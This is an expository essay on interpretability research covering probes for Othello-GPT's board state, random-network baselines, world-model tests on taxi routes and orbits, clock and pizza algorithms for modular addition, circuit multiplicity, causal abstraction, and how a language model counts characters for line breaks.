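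Othello starts with four discs in the middle of an 8×8 board. Black and White take turns to place a disc, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The network was trained on lists that contain only the squares played, such as C5. They don't mention colours, flipped discs or the shape of the board.

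The network has eight layers, with 512 activations per layer for each move in the list, and it outputs a probability for each of the 60 squares where the next disc could go. Li and colleagues trained one version on about 112,000 games between expert players and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Neither version was trained to win.

### What legal moves imply

Li and colleagues measured how often each network's most probable move was illegal. The rate was 0.01 per cent for the network trained on random games, 5.17 per cent for the one trained on expert games, and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain the low rates, because when they removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on the rest, its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

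The state-counting argument proves less here than it did for the ant. At the end of its walk, an ant has only the information it kept, whereas a transformer has the complete list of moves available for every prediction, and that list already differs between histories. We can infer from the network's behaviour that it computes, roughly, a mapping from lists of moves to legal moves. A person would do this by setting up a board and playing through the list, but the argument doesn't show that the network must use a board as an intermediate step.

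A high score for legal moves can also be weak evidence that a network tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simplified Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. Guessing works much less well in Othello, as the untrained network's results show. Still, a network needs to find only one legal move in each position to pass the test, and it might do so with many local rules of thumb, such as "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4 and C4 have probably changed colour".

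### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues looked for the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations in each layer. They tried linear probes and nonlinear ones, which are small two-layer networks. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on expert games | Trained on random games |
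|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes did far better, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes can recover the board accurately when squares are labelled relative to the player about to move. They trained the probes to classify each square as "mine" (belonging to that player), "yours" or "empty". In the best layer, these probes were right for 99.6 per cent of squares, while linear probes for black and white reached only 75 per cent.

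The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal. A linear probe can't read the colour from *m* and *t*, because it would need a weighted sum *am* + *bt* + *c* that is positive in both black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative in both white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The sums for the two black cases add up to 2*c*, and so do the sums for the two white cases, so 2*c* would have to be both positive and negative.

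In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the natural labels, since the rules are the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. It also shows that a failed attempt to decode information is weak evidence that the information is absent, since here it was present. The result isn't limited to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

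### How much of the work the probe does

The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could recover the list from the activations and compute the board itself. A perfect score would then show only that the activations preserved the list. The untrained network provides a partial check, because its random weights scramble the list without erasing all of it. The nonlinear probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on that network, so it evidently couldn't work out the board from the scrambled moves. However, training might leave the moves in a form that is easier for a probe to use.

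Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more direct test of how much a probe can learn by itself. Suppose a probe has to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from a language model's activations. It could simply learn that "walk" is a verb, an example that *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses, without any help from what the model has learned about grammar. To build a control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and relabels all the text accordingly, so that "walk" might always count as a preposition. She then trains the same kind of probe on these labels and calculates:

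> selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In an invented example, a nonlinear probe scores 97 per cent on the real task and 92 on the control, so its selectivity is 5 points. A linear probe that scores 96 and 71 has a selectivity of 25 points, and its success is better evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones at similar accuracy on this task. Earlier researchers had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang suggest thinking of them as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

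The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as showing that a representation encodes the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74 per cent on a control task and so looked like the least selective of those compared, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a probe's success on random labels is due entirely to the probe. This doubt seems reasonable, because activations that clearly identify each word make any labelling of words easier to learn.

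A good control for a probe has to match the shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which of a language model's internal states will work when patched into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting how early a state is. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes in their main analysis did better than these controls. In Othello, the corresponding shortcut is the move number, since the board fills up during the game. Nanda and colleagues found that guessing the most common content of each square at each move number is right 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 99.6 per cent for their probes.

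### A dead salmon and random networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels whose activity seemed to vary with the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. Testing 1,000 unrelated voxels, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, produces about 50 false positives on average.

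*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining networks produce similar false positives. Its equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which can't have learned anything. The researchers fed film reviews to a random version of BERT, an older language model, and looked for activity that indicated whether each review was positive or negative. Some of the activity correlated significantly with the correct label, and a probe predicted the label better than guessing would.

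Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but the probe's success has a different cause. Random layers still pass on information about which words a review contains, and a word such as "terrible" says a lot about the reviewer's opinion. The article therefore proposes comparing a trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. If *k* out of *B* random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the *p*-value is:

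> *p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

With 3 such networks out of 100, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. The researchers applied this test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each:

- For the film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better.
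- For the latitude and longitude of places, they used a small language model called Pythia and randomised only its layers, leaving the trained vectors that stand for the words at the input. Those vectors alone let a probe explain about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the difference was clear.

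The layers that failed the test may still contain the information, but the network hasn't added a detectable amount to what was already in its input. This comparison with the input is the relevant one for a claim about what the network computes.

By this standard, the linear probes for black and white came close to failing, since their accuracy was nearly 80 per cent on the trained network and 73 per cent on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes would presumably pass easily, because their error rate fell from about 25 per cent on the untrained network to 1.7 per cent on the trained one. But passing shows only that training put the board into the activations, not that the network uses the board to choose moves.

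### Changing a square inside the network

Suppose it is Black's turn, A4 is empty, B4 and C4 are white, and D4 is black. Black can play A4 because this traps the two white discs. If a researcher changes the network's representation of B4 to black, the move traps nothing in that row, so the network should stop predicting A4 unless it is legal along another line.

Li and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on 2,000 positions. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe gave the new colour for one square, and repeated this in each of the later layers. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's most probable moves, counting each missing legal move and each illegal one as an error. Nanda and colleagues did the same more simply, by adding the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations.

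| Change to one square | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc in a position that can occur (Li) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc in a position that can't occur (Li) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction (Nanda) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction (Nanda) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

This is good evidence that the network uses its internal representation of the board. The edits changed particular moves as the rules of Othello predict, whereas an edit that only disrupted the network would have produced more errors. The impossible positions are especially informative because they can't have appeared in training, so the network can't have memorised the right moves for each one.

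However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, which suggests that the network doesn't always work out the board first. This became more common towards the end, when most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet editing the board late in the game still worked, with 0.11 errors on average instead of 1.99. The network therefore seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

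Such redundancy can leave several explanations that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a network copies its input *X* (0 or 1) to two units, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Silencing either unit alone changes nothing, as with the two counters in the sealed box, so *A* and *B* could each seem to be the whole circuit. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, because each contains one unit. Researchers can resolve the ambiguity by forcing individual units to particular values. If *X* is 0, setting either *A* or *B* to 1 changes the output to 1, so both units must belong to the circuit. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations.

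### Many small rules

The interventions don't show how the network computes the board from the list of moves. A computer program would start with the four central discs and update the board after each move. This transformer can't do that for a whole game, because each update would have to happen in a later layer than the one before it, and a game can require up to 60 updates while the network has only eight layers.

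In 2024, interpretability researchers traced parts of the computation and found it much less tidy. For example, one neuron becomes active if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, and it then pushes the network towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". This is usually right, because a player who plays A4 has often trapped discs at B4 and C4 between that square and their own disc at D4. But the move may have trapped discs along a different line instead, and then later layers have to correct the neuron's error. The rule also doesn't carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

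The network seems to get from the board to the moves in a similar way. Othello has about a thousand local patterns that make a particular move legal, such as a white disc between an empty square and a black disc. The researchers found hundreds of neurons that detect such patterns almost perfectly, each for a single move. Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 percentage points on average and had almost no effect on other moves. Their best guess was that the network had learned a collection of independent heuristics, but they couldn't rule out that it also runs a simpler algorithm.

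In Othello-GPT, such heuristics seem compatible with a world model, though people often treat the two as alternatives. The heuristics are part of the algorithm that works out the state of the board, which the network represents internally. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, the researchers' account of this work, argues that such an algorithm may be close to the best that a network of this design can do. The heuristics are evidence against the idea that the network has discovered the rule for flipping discs as a person would state it, once for the whole board. They also give a reason to expect errors in positions where the heuristics conflict.

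### Two routes to the same state

Vafa and colleagues looked for such errors without examining the network's internal activity, using tests based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem. If two lists of moves lead to the same board, the same continuations are legal after both. In their compression test, they took two such lists, generated 30 continuations of the first, and checked whether the network accepted each one after the second. They counted a move as accepted if the network gave it a probability above 1 per cent. The pair failed if the network rejected any move.

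The distinction test compares pairs of move lists that lead to different board positions, so some continuations are legal after one list but not the other. Recall is the share of these differences that appear in the network's predictions, and precision is the share of differences in the network's predictions that are real.

They applied both tests to Othello-GPT and to networks they had trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride consists of a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "east" or "north". One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. The map has 4,580 intersections, and a state consists of the car's position and its destination. A perfect score on each test is 1.

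| Network | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, expert games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The Othello network trained on random games, which most of the probing and editing experiments used, passes this test almost perfectly. The version trained on expert games fails almost completely, even though nonlinear probes can read over 90 per cent of the board from it. Being able to read the board from a network therefore doesn't guarantee that the network treats two move sequences that lead to the same board alike.

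How the players reached a position can help predict their next move, because clumsy earlier moves suggest a weak player who will probably make another. This may partly explain the expert network's poor results, but it can't explain illegal moves. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a random 10 per cent of the network's moves with other legal ones, it completed only 5 per cent of games without an illegal move, compared with 97 per cent for the network trained on random games.

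The taxi networks also scored very well on the usual measures. Nearly all of their next turns were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for an untrained network. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. Vafa and colleagues then added detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. The table gives the share of rides that were valid.

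| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The training rides average about 38 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of rides would include one. For the success rate to fall from 99 to 69 per cent, most of those rides must have failed. A driver with a map of Manhattan would find another way from the new position. The network had been trained only on shortest routes, and its near-perfect record on them did not show how it would perform after a detour.

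Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the routes of the network trained on random walks. Their procedure used the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. To test whether occasional errors alone could distort the map this much, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

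The compression test is very strict, so its scores need some caution. Suppose a network treats 99.9 per cent of moves the same way after two routes to the same state. If each of the 30 continuations has 30 moves, the pair has 900 chances to fail and passes only about 41 per cent of the time (0.999⁹⁰⁰), assuming the failures are independent. The scores also depend on the threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the random-walk network's compression score rose to 0.79 and its distinction scores stayed near 1. That network probably has a fairly good map with many small faults. The shortest-route network's failure doesn't depend on the threshold in this way, since its distinction scores stayed low and the detours produced plainly invalid rides.

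### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network's world model helps it with new tasks. They simulated planets moving around a sun under Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict positions from earlier positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on a planet at each point. According to Newton, this force is proportional to *Mm*/*r*², where *M* and *m* are the masses of the sun and the planet and *r* is the distance between them. The network predicted the forces poorly. The formulas that best fitted its predictions did not resemble Newton's, and they changed with the sample of solar systems.

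This shows that accurate prediction doesn't require Newton's law, as the history of astronomy might have suggested. Kepler predicted orbits precisely by treating them as ellipses, before anyone had a theory of gravity. A light planet's path also hardly depends on its own mass, while the force on it does, so a network can predict the path without knowing the mass that the force formula needs. The necessity argument supports only the weaker claim that the network must have enough information to determine where the planet goes next.

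Vafa and colleagues used a similar method with Othello. They randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, trained a network on a few move lists with these labels, and looked at its answers for other lists. They repeated this many times with new labels. Across the repetitions, a network that generalises by board should give the same answer to any two lists that lead to the same board, and often different answers to lists that lead to different boards. Instead, the networks tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves as if they were the same board.

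The labelling test and the editing experiments measure different things, so their results need not conflict. Editing shows that the network's representation of the board affects its moves in the task it learned, while the labelling test shows which information the network uses most readily when it has only a few examples of a new task. Legal moves may be more prominent in its activations than the board, since it was trained only to predict them. This matters in practice because Vafa and colleagues found that networks that scored better on their test also did better when trained further on tasks that depend on the underlying state.

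## Small networks that add on a clock face

Researchers have traced only parts of how Othello-GPT works out the board, but they have come much closer to a complete account of small networks that learn one kind of sum, addition on a clock face. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because a clock starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12 and write 9 + 5 = 2 (mod 12).

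Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so an investigator can try them all, and Moore's difficulty with finite experiments doesn't arise. But two networks that get every sum right give the same answers, even if one has memorised them and the other does arithmetic. State-counting doesn't help either, because the network has both numbers available when it answers, so an investigator has to look inside the network to find out how it adds.

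### Waves in the weights

The network had one layer, with 512 neurons in its main processing step. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the test sums rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

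The trained network represents each number from 0 to 112 as a vector of 128 values. A Fourier transform rewrites any list of 113 values as a constant plus waves that complete 1, 2, 3, ..., 56 cycles over the list. Arbitrary codes for the numbers would need all 56 frequencies. The network's vectors contained only six frequencies with substantial amplitude, and its later parts used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

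A cosine wave and a sine wave of the same frequency together place the numbers on a circle. At frequency 14, each number lies 14/113 of a turn (about 45°) further round than the one before. If *x* and *y* are the angles of the two inputs on one circle, the network can find the position of their sum with a school identity and a similar one for sines:

> cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

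On each circle, the network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1 on every circle. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 on the circle for frequency 14, but only about 1.4 out of 5 in total if all five circles count equally.

The weights and activations match this account closely. The output layer computes the cosine term at frequency 14 from one combination of neurons, which came to 44.6 cos *x* cos *y* − 43.6 sin *x* sin *y*, almost exactly 44 cos(*x* + *y*). The network produces about 1.44 million scores, one for each possible answer to each sum. Five cosine terms, with one fitted coefficient each, explained 95 per cent of the variation in these scores.

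Nanda and colleagues then tested the account by changing the network. They measured the loss, which falls as the network gives the correct answers more probability. Giving all 113 possible answers equal probability produces a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss on the sums |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the neurons with wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten neuron combinations in the account | 0.00000012 |
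| Remove those ten combinations | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |

Removing the ten combinations made the network perform worse than guessing, while removing everything else slightly improved its performance. This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give, because it confirmed the account's prediction about which parts the network did not need.

Looking inside the network also showed that it was gradually replacing its memorised answers with arithmetic long before it could do new sums. The loss did not reflect this change, staying flat on both the training sums and the test sums between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. Over the same passes, deleting the five frequencies did more and more damage to the network's performance on the training sums.

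### Two ways to add 9 and 5

On an ordinary clock, 9 lies at 270° and 5 at 150°, measured clockwise from 12. The obvious way to add them is to add their angles. The sum is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, so the answer is 2 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues call this the clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), and they found that some networks seemed to use a different one.

The pizza algorithm averages the two positions instead. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies at 210°, halfway from the centre to the rim. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, or 2 o'clock again.

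The angle must be doubled because the midpoint may lie on either side of the centre. The midpoint is at 210° for 9 + 5 and at 30° for 1 + 1, and both angles double to 60°. All the pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the areas nearest to that line look like two opposite slices of a pizza.

The clock algorithm always gives the right answer a score of 1, whereas the pizza algorithm gives it a score equal to the midpoint's distance from the centre. This distance is the absolute value of the cosine of half the angle between the two numbers.

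| Sum | Clock: answer | Clock: score | Pizza: answer | Pizza: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 1 | none | 0.00 |

The last row shows the weakness of the pizza algorithm. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is also the centre, but the first pair should give 2 and the second should give 4. A network can get round this by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. With enough circles, a pizza network can get every sum right, and its answers are then the same as a clock network's.

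A layer of very simple neurons can double an angle. Suppose there are twelve neurons, one for each hour, and each is active only when the midpoint lies within 90° of its own direction. For the midpoint of 9 and 5, five of them are active:

| Neuron's direction | 150° | 180° | 210° | 240° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Direction it adds to the output | 300° | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° |

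Each neuron's output weights point at twice the neuron's own angle. The five contributions are symmetrical about 60°, so their sum points to 60°. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the real layer as computing a numerical integral, which is the same idea with more neurons. It also notes that Zhong and colleagues had established the doubling only by listing the layer's outputs for all possible inputs, so they had studied this part of the network by its behaviour.

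### Measurements that separate them

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that added modulo 59. They differed in attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions in its input. In one network, attention used fixed weights, so it could only add the two vectors. In the other, the weights depended on the input, so attention could also multiply, as the clock algorithm requires.

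Their main measurement, distance irrelevance, uses the scores of the correct answers. They group the sums by the difference between the two numbers, measure how much the scores vary within each group, and divide the average by the variation over all sums. A perfect pizza network would get 0, because its score depends only on the difference. The network with fixed attention got 0.17 and the other got 0.85. (A perfect clock network would have no variation to measure, so a high value really means that the scores vary for some other reason.)

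A second test measures how a small change in each number's position affects a score. For 9 + 5 in the clock algorithm, the score for the answer 2 rises fastest when the first point moves in the 270° direction and the second in the 150° direction. These directions are 120° apart, so their similarity is cos 120° = −0.5. In the pizza algorithm only the midpoint matters, so the two directions are always the same and the similarity is 1. The average similarity was 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in the other.

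Zhong and colleagues also deleted all but one circle from the first network. It then got 32.8 per cent of the sums right. It got none right when the two numbers differed by certain amounts, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

An outsider could calculate the distance irrelevance without seeing inside the network if the company that ran it published the network's scores as well as its answers. The scores would then count as behaviour, like the delays of the box with a tape. The second measurement and the deletion of circles require the network's weights.

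### Whether they are one algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each circle in a network narrows down the answer as a remainder does, but more roughly, to numbers that lie close together on that circle, and several circles together leave only one answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and trained networks of both kinds followed this pattern.

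This doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, since two different procedures can share a general strategy, but a second article by several of the same researchers does. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded Zhong's two networks and examined the signals entering all the neurons that share a frequency. In a clock network, these signals should place every sum on the rim of a circle, but in both networks they filled a disc, as the midpoints in the pizza algorithm do. Two dimensions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

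The result for the early part of the network looks solid, but it doesn't explain the difference in the final scores. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in networks trained to add modulo 31, so by this measure they are all clearly clock networks. It also calculates that the clock's waves can explain only 81 per cent of the variation in an artificial pizza network's scores. They explained 95 per cent in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, so that network's output can't be purely pizza. Perhaps all these networks begin by averaging, and some then remove most of the dependence on distance before they answer.

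Whether to call that one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail the word "algorithm" should cover. Everyone in the dispute accepts that the circles exist. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) takes them as established but still investigates exactly how a trained network uses them to add. The deletions of 2023 had confirmed which waves the network needs and what its last layer reads, but they gave little evidence about the step in between because both algorithms end with the same waves.

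### Owls and gerbils

Biologists have a similar dispute about how barn owls and gerbils use arrival times to locate sounds. The owl fits Jeffress's scheme, and its neurons' preferred delays cover the whole range that its head can produce.

In gerbils, many neurons respond most to delays near or beyond the largest that such a small head can produce, roughly an eighth of a millisecond. As a sound moves to the left, firing rises on the right side of the brainstem and falls on the left, and the gerbil could find the direction by comparing the two sides. Researchers found this difference by measuring which delays the neurons respond to most, and could not have found it by watching the animals turn towards sounds.

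Researchers still disagree about what produces the delays in gerbils, and about whether the gerbil's brain compares two totals or uses the more detailed pattern across individual neurons. Harper and McAlpine argued in 2004 that the best code depends on head size and the pitch of the sound, so a single principle could lead to one arrangement in owls and another in gerbils.

### Eighty-five circuits for one function

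Researchers are choosing between two or three accounts of how networks do modular addition. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many accounts would pass the usual tests if someone checked every possibility. They trained a network on XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, with only 18 connections in total.

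First they looked for circuits, by deleting every possible combination of parts and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates, and found that even a single neuron can have several interpretations. Here is an invented example:

| Inputs | Neuron's activity | Counted as 1 if above 0.3 | Counted as 1 if above 0.7 |
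|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes "or" with the lower threshold and "and" with the higher one. The interpretations of neighbouring neurons have to be compatible, which rules out many combinations, but an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit remained, or 45,543 across all circuits.

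Next, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and searched for it in the network. They tested each match with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that copies only the activations that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables. If the match is correct, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's would if that variable changed. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

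Full access to the parts therefore doesn't guarantee a single explanation, as the microprocessor example had already suggested. When each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

These counts probably overstate the difficulty for a task like modular addition. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Many of the "incompatible" explanations also place the same algorithm in different neurons, which may only mean that the network has redundant neurons.

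Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation either, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a circuit in favor of a completely different one. They suggest stricter tests, which would require a justification for everything an explanation leaves out. They also consider accepting several explanations, as long as each lets people predict and control the network. That seems reasonable for an engineer fixing a fault, but it means giving up on finding out which algorithm the network uses.

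### Maps that fit any algorithm

The interchange test is part of a theory called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, partly to prevent "just-so" stories unrelated to a network's internal workings. Under the theory, a network carries out an algorithm if some map translates its states into the algorithm's states so that interventions on one match interventions on the other.

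Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can satisfy this condition for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task. The condition therefore means very little if there is no limit on the map's complexity. The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the activations always identify the input, and a powerful map can calculate from them whatever variable the algorithm uses. The second is that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. After an intervention, the map can therefore translate the altered variable back into activations that give the answer the algorithm requires.

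The map produces the match between the algorithm and the network, much as Anderson's translation let one theory imitate another. Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, such as "Ann and Ben had lunch, and Ben gave a book to", where the next word should be "Ann". The algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear and then picks a name. With complicated maps, it matched language models with random weights on 100 per cent of interventions, although those models can't do the task.

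The usual defence is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not compute much from them. In a language model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their success roughly followed the model's. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start. The linear result therefore seems more informative, although Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even these maps may have learned part of the task. Some networks also seem to store information in forms that no linear map can separate.

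Testing a map on new inputs is a more convincing safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues tested the complicated map on names that weren't used in training, it did badly. The proof shows only that a perfect map exists, and that map may depend on knowing every input in advance. A map learned from a few examples that still works on very different ones is much harder to dismiss.

The wave account of modular addition does well by these standards. It uses linear maps to read the circles, and it explains 95 per cent of the variation in 1.44 million scores with only five fitted coefficients. It doesn't settle whether a network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, but this leaves far less freedom than Sutter and colleagues exploited.

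In language models, a researcher can also test an explanation on other tasks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August, instead of a separate clock for each cycle. Someone who had worked out that mechanism from questions about months could predict which intervention should change the model's answers about weekdays, then check whether it does.

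## A language model that has to count characters

The networks that add on a clock face learned only one task, whereas a commercial language model learns thousands from ordinary text. Few of these tasks have a rule that anyone can write down exactly, but line breaking does. Source code, old emails and court rulings often limit the number of characters per line, so a model that continues such a text has to start a new line before any word that won't fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Their employer, the AI company Anthropic, released this small model in October 2024.

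### What the line breaks imply

A person can see the margin of a page. The model receives only tokens, which are words or pieces of words that arrive as arbitrary numbers, and nothing in those numbers shows how many letters a token has. The text doesn't state its width either, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. Here is the start of the Gettysburg Address with at most 40 characters per line:

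| Line | Length | Next word | Possible widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four score and seven years ago our | 34 | fathers | 34 to 41 |
| fathers brought forth on this continent, | 40 | a | 40 or 41 |

The first line is 34 characters long, so the width must be at least 34. It can be at most 41, because adding a space and "fathers" would have brought that line to 42. The second line narrows the width to 40 or 41. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model put line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

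Now suppose that the width is 50, the current line has 42 characters, and the next word is "aluminum." With its space and full stop it takes up 10 characters, which would bring the line to 52, so the model should start a new line. The other rows of this table change one quantity at a time:

| Characters so far | Line width | Next word needs | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50 | 10 | line break |
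| 38 | 50 | 10 | the word |
| 42 | 55 | 10 | the word |
| 42 | 50 | 7 | the word |

Changing any one of the three quantities alone can change the right answer, so a system that breaks lines correctly at all widths must be sensitive to all three. The model's weights must also hold information about token lengths, since the input doesn't. And the model must have some estimate of the next word before writing it. If it broke lines only when fewer than six characters were left, it would put the nine-character "aluminum." in a space of eight.

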